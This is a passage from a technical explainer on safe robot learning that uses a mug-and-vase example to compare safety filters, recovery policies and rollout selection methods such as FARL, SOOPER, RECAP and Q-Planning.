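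Recovery RL's critic estimates risk over the whole future, while FARL's world model predicts only a few steps ahead. Short predictions are easier to get right, but they can miss a danger that is already unavoidable. If the arm needs six steps to brake and the model predicts five steps ahead, it can't predict a collision until the arm is too close to stop.

Li and colleagues update only the task policy during online finetuning. They freeze the recovery policy because they have little failure data, and they freeze the world model too. This prevents a bad update from weakening either safety component, but it also means the world model can't learn from a collision it failed to predict. *FAITH* (2026), which includes experiments on humanoids, instead keeps training its safety critic and filter, and it retains old unsafe steps so that the networks don't forget them.

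Li and colleagues tested FARL on a Franka arm with three tasks: pushing an object around a wall, pushing one past a flower that a person kept moving, and kicking a ball across uneven turf without sending it out of bounds. Each kind of demonstration took 10 to 20 minutes of teleoperation, for a total of 30 to 60 minutes per task. Over 50 training episodes, FARL had 73.1% fewer failures requiring human intervention than Uni-O4, which uses the same kind of reinforcement learning without the safety parts.

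The study counted failures on the real robot by state-action pair, not by episode. An arm that pressed against the wall for ten steps would add ten failures, so a method could improve its score by making the arm back away sooner after a collision. Backing away sooner is little help with glass, which may break on first contact.

The paper also reports an 11.3% average improvement in performance, which is the rise in FARL's return (the total reward in an episode) from its own starting level. By the same calculation, Uni-O4 improved by 15.0%. FARL finished ahead on two of the three tasks, but it had also started ahead on both. The results show that a robot can still learn with a safety critic and a recovery policy in place, but they don't show that it learns faster.

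In simulation, Li and colleagues could run training for a million steps per task. They obtained failure demonstrations by adding noise to the pretrained policy's actions. FARL had 43.6% fewer failure episodes than Uni-O4 on average. The researchers also replaced FARL's world-model prediction with Recovery RL's critic and, in a separate test, its recovery policy with a planner that searched for safe actions inside the world model. These are the average numbers of failure episodes:

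| Task | FARL | Recovery RL's critic | Planner instead of recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a puck, stay in bounds | 951 | 1,251 | 1,112 |
| Kick a ball, stay in bounds | 879 | 1,687 | 2,023 |
| Push a fragile object around a wall | 3,393 | 4,234 | 3,753 |
| Push an object past a vase | 1,915 | 2,175 | 2,229 |

On the vase task, which is close to the engineers' own, FARL's lead over the alternatives is smaller than the spread between its runs (±711), so it may be due to chance. Its collision rate of one every 522 steps is more worrying, because at that rate 1,000 mug rollouts of 100 steps each would break about 190 vases.

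### What FARL's theorem assumes

Li and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why replacing risky actions should also improve task performance. It uses the advantage of an action, which is how much more reward the action leads to than the policy's average choice in the same state. Let $p$ be the probability that the task policy proposes a risky action, $\delta$ the difference in average advantage between safe and risky actions, and $\epsilon_{\text{rec}}$ the probability that the recovery policy's action is unsafe. The theorem is

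$$\Delta J_{\text{FARL}} \ge \Delta J_{\text{baseline}} + p\,\delta\,(1-\epsilon_{\text{rec}}) - O(\epsilon_{\text{rec}})$$

where $\Delta J$ is the improvement in the policy and the last term shrinks with $\epsilon_{\text{rec}}$.

The main assumption is that $\delta$ is positive, meaning safe actions earn more reward. This is reasonable if a failure ends the episode or greatly reduces the reward. But if the mug arm's reward depends only on speed, a shortcut that brushes the vase can have the higher advantage. The theorem therefore doesn't cover cases where safety and reward conflict.

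Even with a positive $\delta$, the conclusion doesn't follow. The assumption concerns the average safe action, whereas the robot executes whichever one the recovery policy picks. Here is an invented counterexample for one state:

| Action | Probability | Advantage | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go around the vase | 40% | +3 | yes |
| Retreat to the start | 10% | −7 | yes |
| Squeeze past the vase | 50% | −1 | no |

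The safe actions have an average advantage of $(0.4\times3-0.1\times7)/0.5 = 1$, so $\delta$ is 2. A recovery policy that always retreats is never unsafe, so $\epsilon_{\text{rec}}$ is 0 and the theorem guarantees a gain of at least $0.5\times2=1$. But each replacement lowers the advantage from −1 to −7, and this happens half the time, so the average loss is 3. The proof requires the recovery action to be at least as good as the average safe one, and neither assumption ensures that.

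Also, the theorem in effect compares how much reward the two robots earn while collecting data, not how much they learn from it. This is because the proof defines the baseline's improvement as the average advantage of the policy's own actions, which is always zero, as it is in the table.

### Which action belongs in the record

Suppose the task policy proposes moving towards the vase, but the safety model makes the arm lift the mug instead. The software must record the state, an action, the reward and the next state. The reward and next state resulted from the lift, so the software could store either the lift or the move that the task policy proposed, and the designer has to choose which.

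Whether to store the action the policy proposed or the one the robot executed depends partly on the learning algorithm. An on-policy algorithm needs data from the current policy. The most common one in robotics is PPO (proximal policy optimization), which raises the probability of recorded actions that did better than expected and lowers the probability of those that did worse. This calculation assumes that the policy sampled those actions. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, therefore say that an on-policy algorithm must store the proposed action, together with the result of the executed one. The filter then becomes part of the environment, as if the command "move towards the vase" made the arm lift.

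Storing the wrong action can make PPO favour unsafe actions. Suppose the lift takes extra time, so the return is below average. PPO then makes the recorded action less likely. This discourages moving towards the vase if the record contains the proposal, but if it contains the lift, other actions become more likely, possibly including the move towards the vase.

FARL stores the executed recovery action and trains with PPO. Li and colleagues did not test the alternative, so it is unclear how much this choice affected their results. FAITH also uses PPO but bases the update on the proposed action.

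An off-policy algorithm can learn from actions that another policy chose, so it is valid to record either the action the robot executed or the one the task policy proposed. The policy can learn what lifting does from the executed action, or what the filtered robot does when the policy proposes moving towards the vase from the proposal. Recovery RL trains its task policy off-policy on the proposals. When Thananjeyan and colleagues stored the executed action instead, the robot rarely completed the task, because the policy never learned what its own proposals led to and could keep repeating them.

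Storing proposals has a drawback, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls action aliasing. If a filter replaces many unsafe proposals with the same safe action, they all have the same result, and the learner can't tell which was closest to being safe. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from balancing a pole on a cart. In a run that stopped improving, the filter mapped 55% of the possible actions to a single one, and the learned value varied by less than 0.001 across the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a healthy run.

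A common remedy is to subtract a penalty for the size of the correction:

$$r' = r - \alpha\,\lVert a_{\text{proposed}} - a_{\text{executed}}\rVert^2$$

Suppose the filter moves every unsafe target back to the nearest safe point. The penalty is $\alpha$ for a target 1 cm inside the forbidden zone and $25\alpha$ for one 5 cm inside, so the policy can learn which direction is safe. The penalty suits a recovery policy less well. If the recovery action is a full retreat, the distance to it mainly measures how much the proposed action differed from a retreat, rather than how unsafe it was.

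Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested this penalty on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight slightly larger than the permitted area. They also filtered every action and began each episode in a state from which the filter could find a safe path. With PPO, 0.22% of training steps broke a limit, compared with 82.8% for ordinary training and 67.0% for the best version that penalised violations instead. Filtered training reached a return of 200 out of 250 in 2.5 times fewer steps than ordinary training, though each step took five times as long to compute. The physical drone flew only controllers that had finished training, so the experiment didn't test learning on real hardware.

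A policy that will eventually run without the filter has to learn the safe actions. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) therefore trains policies to imitate the executed actions, giving more weight to those that led to higher reward and to steps where the filter intervened.

### Does a filter limit what the policy can learn?

It seems obvious that a robot that may not try everything will end up with a worse policy. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that this need not happen. Their result concerns a perfect filter, which has to do two things in every state where the robot can still stay safe forever:

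- whatever the policy proposes, the executed action is safe
- if the proposal is already safe, the filter leaves it unchanged

An action is safe here only if every possible next state is one from which the robot can still avoid failure.

The proof shows that the best return achievable behind a perfect filter equals the best return of any safe policy. A policy that is already safe runs unchanged behind the filter, so the best filtered return is at least as high as the best safe return. It can't be higher, because every filtered policy executes only safe actions. An algorithm that eventually finds the best policy in the filtered environment has therefore also found the best safe policy, provided the same filter stays on afterwards.

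But to be perfect, the filter must account for every possible disturbance, and if disturbances can be arbitrarily large, there may be no safe state. The filter must also stay the same throughout training, and every episode must begin in a safe state. Even the best filter in the maze study by Mootz and colleagues blocked some safe actions and let some unsafe ones through. A filter that keeps the mug arm 10 cm from the vase when 2 cm would be enough could rule out the fastest safe route, and the policy could not learn that route however long it trained.

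The theorem also covers only algorithms that are guaranteed to converge. Training with ordinary neural networks has no such guarantee, and the pole-balancing runs show that it can stall. The algorithm may never find the best policy, even if the filter allows that policy.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car, using two tasks and five training runs for each. The first filter simulated the proposed action followed by a safe stop, and allowed the action only if the car could stop without a collision. It had no violations. The second used a learned safety value and had some violations, but fewer than either of two standard methods without a filter. With both filters, the car's return matched or exceeded that of the standard methods. When the task was to drive fast around a circle inside four walls, the car learned fastest with the first filter, probably because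 it spent less time hitting walls. The first filter's guarantee holds only where stopping is safe, as it is for the car.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

FARL's recovery policy knows only how to get away from danger. SOOPER, a method by Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, falls back on a policy that can do the whole task, but cautiously. For the mug arm, this could be a slow policy that always goes around the vase in a wide arc. The robot may explore with action $a$ in state $s$ as long as

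$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q(s,a) < d$$

Here $c_{<t}$ is the discounted cost of the harm done so far in the episode, and $d$ is the limit on that cost for the whole episode. $Q(s,a)$ is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes action $a$ and then follows the cautious policy. The estimate is higher where the predictions of the networks in SOOPER's world model differ.

Suppose the budget is 0.1, the arm has done no harm in ten steps, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. An action with an estimated harm of 0.08 gives a discounted total of 0.07, so the arm may try it. An action with an estimate of 0.15 gives 0.14, which is over the budget, so the cautious policy takes over.

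The exploring policy trains inside the world model. An imagined episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over, and the exploring policy then receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the cautious policy would earn from there. Training therefore teaches it to avoid handovers whenever it can safely do better. A bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain encourages the robot to collect data there, and that data lets it explore more widely later.

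Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every training episode respects the budget, and that the average reward lost relative to the best safe policy shrinks towards zero. The proof needs a cautious policy that is safe under every plausible model of the robot, as well as known limits on how abruptly the robot's behaviour can change. In the experiments, a remote-controlled race car making 60 decisions a second learned to reach a goal behind three tyres. It started with a policy from a simulator and roughly doubled its reward during training. Averaged across five runs, the car stayed within the budget throughout.

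The budget limits expected cost, which is a weaker guarantee than a perfect filter provides. If a broken vase costs 1 and the discount is ignored, a budget of 0.05 allows an average of 50 broken vases in 1,000 rollouts. The engineers could lower the budget to 0.001, but then the model's uncertainty alone might exceed it, and the arm would never leave the cautious policy. Wendl and colleagues leave limits on the probability of reaching particular states to future work.

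A filter can also adapt to errors in its model. *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Lu, Gosain et al., 2025) starts with an approximate model of the robot's motion and makes a reachability filter more conservative where the model and the real robot differ. The method works with any off-policy algorithm, and a Turtlebot 2, a small wheeled robot, learned with the filter running and minimal human intervention. Such a filter doesn't meet two conditions of the optimality theorem, because it changes over time and may block safe actions. That is probably a sensible tradeoff when the robot's model is known to be wrong in places.

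### Exploring close to what people showed

Another approach is to limit what the policy proposes in the first place. Adding random noise to each motor command makes an arm jerk about, and most of the resulting movements are useless. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *SOE*, instead vary the latent state. Training penalises their encoder for keeping anything that doesn't help to choose an action. To explore, the software samples nearby latent states:

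$$z \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu,\ (\alpha\sigma)^2\big)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the encoder's average and spread for the current scene and $\alpha$ sets how far to explore. A decoder turns $z$ into a sequence of actions. The result tends to be a different but plausible way of doing the task, such as approaching the mug from further left. A person can also choose among several proposed movements.

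In one real-world task, a policy was first trained on 50 demonstrations of hanging a mug on a rack. After one round of collecting rollouts and retraining, SOE raised its success rate from 47% to 56%, while the same policy without added exploration fell to 38%. Jin and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 50.8% over three tasks with human steering. Without steering, the average was about 30%.

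SOE has no safety critic, and the study measured safety only by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. SOE's jerk was close to the original policy's and well below that of an earlier exploration method. Smooth movements are easier on the motors, but an arm moving smoothly can still hit something. The engineers could still use SOE to propose actions and a safety model to check them.

*SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) combines risk prediction with recovery to let a mobile robot with an arm learn household tasks from a single video of a person. The robot samples actions close to the person's movements and executes those with the lowest predicted risk. Several networks trained in simulation predict this risk, each for one type of failure, such as a collision, excessive force or a lost grip. If every sampled action looks unsafe, the robot reverses its last action and tries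 something else. If it hasn't found a way forward after 50 actions, it goes back further and changes its grasp. In one task, the robot first held a saucepan as the person had, but couldn't lower it into the sink without hitting the edge. It succeeded after switching to a grasp from above.

A human observer judged 0.6% of SafeMimic's actions unsafe, compared with 14.2% when the robot explored without the risk predictions. Even at 0.6%, about 45% of rollouts with 100 actions would contain at least one unsafe action if unsafe actions occurred independently. The robot completed at least two of five attempts on each of seven tasks.

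The networks need simulated scenes similar to the real ones, and they cover only failures that someone has listed in advance. They are also defined to predict only whether the next state will be unsafe, so they can't predict a collision that is several actions away but already unavoidable. Reversing the last action can close a drawer again, but Bahety and colleagues acknowledge that it can't undo dropping an object.

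## Choosing which rollouts to train on, and the risks of unsafe ones

After the mug arm finishes its 1,000 rollouts, the engineers have to choose which ones to train on. Suppose the supervisor and the safety model prevented any breakage but allowed some light touches. The arm succeeded in 700 rollouts and brushed the vase in 100 of those. The vase stood in the direct path in 120 of the successful rollouts, including all 100 in which the arm touched it.

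The simplest choice is to keep every successful rollout, which treats all 700 alike. The kitchen tests by Fan and colleagues showed that unsafe successes are common enough for this to matter.

### Why unsafe actions come back

Behaviour cloning reproduces the mix of actions recorded in each situation. To see why, take a single situation with $n$ recorded steps, of which $n_a$ contain action $a$. These steps contribute

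$$-\sum_a n_a \log \pi(a)$$

to the loss, where $\pi(a)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$. The probabilities add up to 1, so training can only raise one by lowering another. Shifting a little probability from action $b$ to action $a$ changes the loss at the rate $n_b/\pi(b) - n_a/\pi(a)$. At the minimum no shift helps, so $n_a/\pi(a)$ is the same for every action, and therefore

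$$\pi(a) = \frac{n_a}{n}$$

A trained policy thus repeats an unsafe action as often as the action appears in recordings of the same situation, regardless of its share of the whole dataset. If the arm brushed the vase in 83% of the recordings with the vase in its path, a perfectly trained policy will also brush it 83% of the time in that situation. Longer training only brings the policy closer to that rate.

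A real network can't treat every situation separately, because it uses the same parameters for similar images, and this can make unsafe behavior more likely. Suppose the arm went straight to the shelf in all 580 successes without the vase in its path. If the network can't distinguish images with the vase from images without it, it learns to go straight 97% of the time (680 of 700 cases), whether or not the vase is there.

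A policy that outputs a single movement and trains on squared error learns the average of the recorded movements. If half the recordings pass a vase 12 cm to the left and half pass it 12 cm to the right, the average path goes through the vase, even though every recording was safe.

*Behavior Uncloning* (2026) gives the example of a policy that learns from varied demonstrations to hand over a knife both handle-first and blade-first. Both ways complete the handover, so a success label can't distinguish them. The paper's method, MoRE, corrects the policy after it has been trained, using a short extra round of training. A classifier recognises the unwanted behaviour and provides a signal that moves the policy away from it, while a second loss keeps the wanted behaviour close to the original.

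### What a safety filter leaves behind

The engineers could run their safety model over the 700 successes and keep only those it accepts. Suppose it accepts 10% of the unsafe rollouts and rejects 5% of the safe ones.

| Training data | Unsafe overall | Unsafe with the vase in the path |
|---|---|---|
| Every success | 100 of 700 (14%) | 100 of 120 (83%) |
| Successes the safety model accepts | 10 of 580 (1.7%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |

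A dataset that is 98% safe sounds clean, but a policy that learned from it would still brush the vase about one time in three when the vase is in the way. The reason is easiest to see in odds, the number of unsafe rollouts divided by the number of safe ones. If $m$ is the miss rate and $r$ the share of safe rollouts rejected, then

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{m}{1-r}$$

The filter multiplies the odds of a touch by about 0.105 everywhere. Near the vase, odds of 5 to 1 become about 0.53 to 1. To get the share of touches there below 1%, the safety model would have to miss fewer than 0.2% of touches.

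Adding more safe examples of the same situation also helps. If the vase stood in the path in 40 of the original 200 demonstrations, adding those 40 lowers the local share from 34% to 14%. Human reviewers need to watch only the 120 successes with the vase in the path, which takes 20 minutes at ten seconds each.

### Keeping only the repairs

Rui, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement*, train on none of the policy's own actions. Their robot has a library of skills, which are separate policies for short steps such as grasping a cube or opening a drawer. The skills correct the task policy like this:

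1. While the task policy is in control, a detector scores the current image together with the next 16 planned actions. It learned to give low scores starting 16 steps before a recorded failure, so it can react while a repair is still possible.
2. If the score falls below zero, a vision-language model picks the skill that fits the scene.
3. The skill takes control, and the vision-language model checks whether the repair worked. If it didn't, the skill tries again. After three failed retries, the software discards the rollout.
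4. The task policy resumes control and continues with the rest of the task.
5. If the model judges the whole task complete, the software adds the successful repairs to the original demonstrations, and the task policy trains on both.

The published tests ran the task policy without the skills. Two alternatives used the same robot. One trained on extra human demonstrations that lasted as long in total as the repairs, and the other ran the skills one after another under human guidance.

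| Task | Extra demonstrations | Skills in sequence | Training on repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack three cubes (success) | 80% | 77% | 83% |
| Put tape in a drawer (success) | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Make coffee (progress) | 46% | 39% | 71% |
| Sweep blocks and put the broom away (progress) | 63% | 55% | 84% |

On the drawer task, the first policy failed all 20 attempts, so there were no successes to copy. After one round of repairs, it succeeded in 7 of 20. The smaller differences between methods may be due to chance, since each method had only one training run per task and the lead in cube stacking was one extra success in 30 attempts.

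For the mug arm, this method would keep the policy's touches of the vase out of the training data. But the detector predicts task failure, so if the arm brushes the vase and still gets the mug onto the shelf, no repair is triggered and the policy gets no example of how to go around the vase. The engineers would have to count touches as failures when they train the detector. They would also need a separate check for touches made by the skills, because the vision-language model judged only whether a step was completed, which it got right in 90 to 95% of cases, and a skill can complete a step while scraping the vase.

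### Labelling actions by advantage

The $\pi^*_{0.6}$ system, whose method Amin and colleagues call RECAP, keeps failures in the training data and relies on its labels to separate better actions from worse ones. The label depends on the advantage, which measures how much faster the task progressed than predicted:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $r_k$ is the reward of −1 per step, and $V(o)$ is the predicted total reward from the situation in image $o$ onwards. On a path to success, this total is minus the number of steps remaining.

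Suppose the mug arm is predicted to need 60 more steps. If it brushes past the vase for ten steps and is then predicted to need 40 more, the advantage is $-10-40+60=+10$. If it starts a detour and is predicted to need 55 more after ten steps, the advantage is $-10-55+60=-5$. With the threshold at zero, brushing the vase is labelled "positive" and the detour "negative". Since the policy runs with the "positive" label, the method would favour the touch more strongly than plain behaviour cloning would. The derivation above still applies, but to the actions within each label.

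The remedy is to count every rollout in which the arm touches the glass as a failure. The penalty for failure should then lower the predicted value as the arm heads for the glass, which makes the advantage of that movement negative. A test with folded T-shirts suggests that a strict definition of success can remove a specific fault. The shirt had to end up with its collar facing up, and the researchers started it in a position from which the policy often got this wrong. After two rounds of 600 rollouts, without human corrections, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. However, a light touch on glass is harder for a person rating a video to see than a collar.

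RECAP always labels human corrections as positive, which Amin and colleagues say is reasonable if experts always correct well. But an operator who brushes a vase while rescuing a mug would add a positive example of brushing the vase to the training data.

On folding varied laundry and making espresso, training on robot experience with this method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved failures. Two more conventional reinforcement learning methods did much worse when trained on the same T-shirt data.

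Training on more of a policy's own data doesn't reliably improve it, even leaving safety aside. *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data* (2026) tested similar training on a robot that moves chess pieces. One experiment combined 1,000 demonstrations with 1,000 rollouts from a policy that succeeded 32% of the time, and another combined 10,000 demonstrations with 10,000 rollouts from a policy that succeeded 60% of the time. Neither copying the successful rollouts nor conditioning on advantage beat plain behaviour cloning by more than the evaluation noise. About 1,000 rollouts with human coaching brought no consistent gain either.

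### Replacing the action that failed

An advantage label marks a bad action but doesn't provide a better one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failure*, generate the missing action with a policy, a world model and a value model, all of which first learned from videos of people handling objects. For each state in a failed rollout, their method, DGAC, works like this:

1. It searches the successful rollouts for states with similar predicted progress and picks the one that looks most similar. If even that one differs too much, the method generates no correction.
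2. The policy generates several candidate actions, each partly steered by the successful example.
3. The world model predicts the result of each candidate, and the value model scores it.
4. The candidate with the highest score replaces the failed action in the training data.

The policy then trains with advantage labels, as in RECAP. On five tasks, average success rose from 41.3% to 76.0% after 20 rollouts per task and to 85.3% after 20 more. RECAP without human corrections reached 61.3%. People reset the scenes and marked the outcomes but gave no corrections.

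Chen and colleagues also executed corrections directly from 30 failed states. The highest-scoring candidate led to success in 63% of cases, the middle one in 33% and the lowest in 3%. The scores therefore helped identify corrections that worked, but more than a third of the highest-scoring ones still failed. A policy trained with randomly chosen corrections succeeded 52.0% of the time, worse than the 62.7% from training on the same rollouts without corrections.

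The method has trouble with irreversible failures. Of the 37 failed rollouts the researchers examined, 8 had reached a point where nobody could complete the task. The checks rejected most frames from these 8, but 18% of the frames after the error still produced training examples, which made up about 7% of all corrections. If the vase broke, such an example might teach the arm to carry on through the broken glass instead of stopping. The method also would not correct a touch in a successful rollout, because it only corrects failed ones.

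### Learning from failures without copying them

*Beyond Imitation* (Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes Q-Planning, which trains a separate value function $Q$ on every rollout, successful or not, to predict whether a sequence of actions will lead to success. The policy's parameters stay fixed, so training on a failure can't make the policy more likely to propose the actions that caused it.

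At run time the policy proposes $N$ action sequences $a_1,\dots,a_N$, and the robot executes their weighted average:

$$\bar a = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n a_n, \qquad w_n \propto e^{Q(a_n)/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ controls how strongly the scores affect the weights.

A real two-armed robot practised two tasks for five rounds of 20 rollouts, starting from a policy trained on 100 demonstrations. Giridhar and colleagues compared this with finetuning the policy on its successes:

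| Task | Original policy | Finetuned on successes | Q-Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cups | 40% | 55% | 90% |
| Put a card into a wallet | 25% | 30% | 80% |

Selecting actions with a value function trained only on demonstrations already gave 65% and 40%, and practice produced the rest of the gain.

The value function can only select from actions the policy proposes, so it can't choose a detour if the mug policy never proposes one. It also needs someone to label each rollout. If the label is task success, a rollout in which the robot brushes the glass but still completes the task counts as a good example. Discounting makes faster successes more valuable, so the direct path past the glass may even score higher than the detour.

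Averaging safe proposals can also produce an unsafe one. In the paper, $\lambda$ is 1 and the scores lie between 0 and 1, so no proposal can get more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. If one safe proposal passes the vase 12 cm to the left with a score of 0.6, and another passes it 12 cm to the right with a score of 0.5, their weighted average is only 0.6 cm left of centre and hits the vase. Executing only the best proposal avoids this. In simulation it reached 95% on a set of long tasks, compared with 99% for averaging, and that reduction would be acceptable near glass.

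### Are failures worth keeping?

The Q-Planning results are a good argument for keeping failed rollouts. These rollouts show what goes wrong in the states the policy itself reaches, which demonstrations rarely cover. *Failing Forward* (2026) uses failures more directly. It trains one action generator on successes and another on failures, then steers the robot away from actions typical of failure. It can also correct failed trajectories with a motion planner and add the corrected versions to the successful data.

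The argument against keeping failed rollouts is that they take up training time. *LEAF* (2026) finetuned two policies on successes and failures, with the outcome written into the instruction, and asked for "success" at run time. The number of training steps stayed the same, so each policy trained on fewer successful demonstrations. None of the versions trained this way solved more than 3 of 31 new test cases on the first attempt, while one of the two policies had solved 5 after training on successes alone. The numbers are small, but there is no sign that the failures helped.

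How training uses failures seems to matter more than whether the dataset contains them. A value function can learn from a failure that an action is bad without making the policy more likely to take it. A policy trained to imitate failures labelled as such has to learn to reproduce them, and it then depends on the label to separate them from good behaviour. If the label is wrong or has too little effect on the network's output, the policy can reproduce the failures in normal operation.

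The mug arm's 100 touches should therefore be left out of the imitation data but not deleted, because the safety model lacked such examples of danger before exploration began. An engineer can also keep the part of a rollout before it became unsafe, provided that part didn't lead to the touch. This is hard to judge, because the actions that led to contact may have come many steps earlier.

### Safe data can still produce unsafe behaviour

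Even if the engineers removed every touch from the training data, the policy could still cause harm by using a skill in the wrong situation. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HAZARDARENA* with pairs of tasks that need nearly the same movements but differ in whether the result is safe. For example, the robot puts a plug into a suitable slot in one task and pushes an object into a power socket in the other.

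The researchers finetuned four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of safe tasks only. Success rates rose during training on both safe and hazardous tasks, although the policies had never been trained on a hazardous instruction. By the end, $\pi_0$ completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the hazardous ones in simulation.

The completion rate understates the problem, because a robot can fail at a dangerous task through clumsiness rather than by avoiding it. The benchmark therefore also records a "commit" when the robot reaches a position from which the harm is about to happen. $\pi_0$ reached this point in 61% of the hazardous tasks. Two policies with the same completion rate can differ in how often they nearly cause harm.

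The pattern also appeared on a real Franka arm, where the researchers used harmless stand-ins such as a soft doll for a baby. Each figure comes from 100 attempts per instruction:

| Training data | Safe tasks completed | Hazardous tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Safe demonstrations | 46.0% | 39.6% |
| Safe demonstrations and refusals | 47.4% | 0.4% |

Software generated the refusal demonstrations, in which the robot starts the hazardous task, approaches the object and returns to its resting position before the commit point. The training data contained equal numbers of refusal and safe demonstrations. Training on the refusals nearly eliminated hazardous completions without reducing average performance on the safe tasks.

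The policy may have learned to recognise certain instructions and objects rather than danger in general. In simulation, the remaining failures occurred mainly in pairs of safe and unsafe tasks that look and sound alike, such as handing a baby a toy and handing a baby a knife. Training on refusals generated for one set of hazards may not help with others.

Chen and colleagues also tried a vision-language model that could block the policy's actions. It detected every electrical, fire and privacy hazard but none of the property hazards, which would include a broken vase. The engineers should therefore test such a model on vases before relying on it to clean their data.

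Keeping only successful rollouts makes it harder for a policy to learn when to stop. Suppose a robot arm is moving a mug to a shelf and a vase blocks every route. If the arm correctly stops, the mug never reaches the shelf, and the software discards the rollout as a failure. The remaining data contain no examples of stopping. Engineers should label justified stops separately and keep them. *MANIGUARD* (2026) reports that finetuning on safety-annotated data raises safe success, although some rollouts remain unsafe.

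### What happens over repeated rounds

A finetuned policy usually collects the data for the next round, so a bias in the selection can grow from round to round. In the mug example, suppose the vase stood in the path in 200 of the 1,000 rollouts. The arm brushed the vase in 125 of these and completed the task in 100 of those 125 (80%). It took the detour in the other 75 and completed the task in 20 (27%). Keeping only the successful rollouts raises the share in which the arm touches the vase from 63% to 83%, because the task is easier to complete by brushing past the vase than by taking the detour.

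If each policy trains only on the latest successes and copies their proportions exactly, this selection triples the odds of a touch every round. A safety filter works against it, but its effect depends on which touches it misses. Suppose 10 of the 100 touches involved the arm's elbow and the rest involved the mug. The table compares a filter that misses a random 10% with one that catches every mug touch and misses every elbow touch. Both miss 10% at first, and both reject 5% of the safe rollouts. The figures are the share of touches in the training data when the vase is in the path:

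| Round | No safety filter | Random misses | Elbow touches always missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 34% | 34% |
| 2 | 94% | 14% | 62% |
| 3 | 98% | 5% | 84% |

If the filter misses touches at random, it removes them faster than selecting for success adds them. If it has a blind spot, it removes every kind of touch except the one it can't detect, and the policy shifts towards that kind. By the second round, the filter misses every touch the policy makes, but its miss rate on the original test set would still be 10%. Only new human labels on accepted rollouts would reveal the change. Keeping the original demonstrations in the data, as Rui and colleagues do, slows this shift. Amin and colleagues restart each round from the pretrained model to avoid drift, but this doesn't remove unsafe rollouts already in the dataset.

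A filter that rejects too much causes a different bias. If it rejects any rollout that comes within 10 cm of the vase, it may remove all 120 successes with the vase in the path. The policy then has no new data for the situation where it needs data most. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, use predicted risk to choose training scenarios, then correct for picking some types too often. They point out that this correction can change how often the selected scenarios appear but can't restore any that were never selected.

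Selecting only difficult cases can also make a policy worse at ordinary ones. In a simple classification test, He and colleagues trained networks on two datasets of equal size. One covered ten rare regions but repeated a single ordinary one, and the other did the reverse. Networks trained on the varied rare cases were more accurate on rare regions missing from the other dataset (77% versus 45%), but less accurate on ordinary regions (71% versus 92%). For their robots, the researchers therefore keep the original policy and switch to the specialised one when predicted risk is high. They also give every scenario some chance of selection. The engineers could do something similar by sending a random sample of rejected rollouts to a person.

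*Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) describes a known failure of repeated self-training, in which a policy keeps practising from starting conditions it has already mastered. To check for this, the paper measures the area enclosed by the starting states from which the policy succeeds, after reducing them to a few dimensions. The area grew from 79.7 to 94.5 over three rounds, so the policy's range was expanding. But the area depends only on the outermost successful states, so scenes with a vase in the path could disappear from the interior without changing it.

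### Can a gate stop the decline?

In *Gated Recursive Self-Improvement for Robot Policies*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) test each new policy and its predecessor on the same 200 fresh scenes in a simulator. The new policy replaces the old one only if it succeeds at least as often.

The gate made a large difference when the policy was trained to imitate its own successful rollouts. On one set of simulated tasks, average success fell from 59.3% to 45.5% over six rounds without the gate, but only from 60.2% to 58.0% with it. The worst run without the gate ended at 1.2%. Success probably fell partly because practice used deliberately random actions, so even successful rollouts contained poor movements. Repeated practice improved the policy when it was trained with a reinforcement learning method that also learned from failures, and collecting data with the latest version of the policy worked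 better than collecting it all with the first.

But this gate measures only task success, and a gate like this would favour the less safe policy in the mug example. There, raising the share of touches from 63% to 83% also raises success with the vase in the path from 60% to 71%, and overall success by about 2 points. The measured difference between two policies varied with a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so the less safe policy would pass about three times out of four.

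The engineers could add a rule that rejects a new policy if it touches the vase more often than the old one. The test scenes must include enough vases, and a person, not the safety model that selected the data, has to label the touches. Otherwise the rule will miss the same touches as the filter, and a policy that has switched from touching the vase with the mug to touching it with the robot's elbow will look safer in every round.

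Even for task success, the gate can miss a problem in the data. In one of Wang and colleagues' runs, success during practice fell from 58% to 3%, while the accepted policy still scored 64.5% on validation. Practice sampled actions at random from the policy's probabilities, whereas validation always used the most probable action, which may explain the difference. On a physical arm, each failed attempt during practice could also have touched the vase, so the engineers need to track touches during collection as well as at the gate.

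## Using the safety model inside imitation training

During imitation training, engineers can use a safety model to weight each recorded step, replace unsafe recorded actions with safe ones, or add a penalty to the loss. They can also use it to generate examples of recovery that the recordings lack. These methods allow finer control than keeping or discarding whole rollouts, since discarding a rollout loses its good steps and keeping it gives every step the same influence on the policy.

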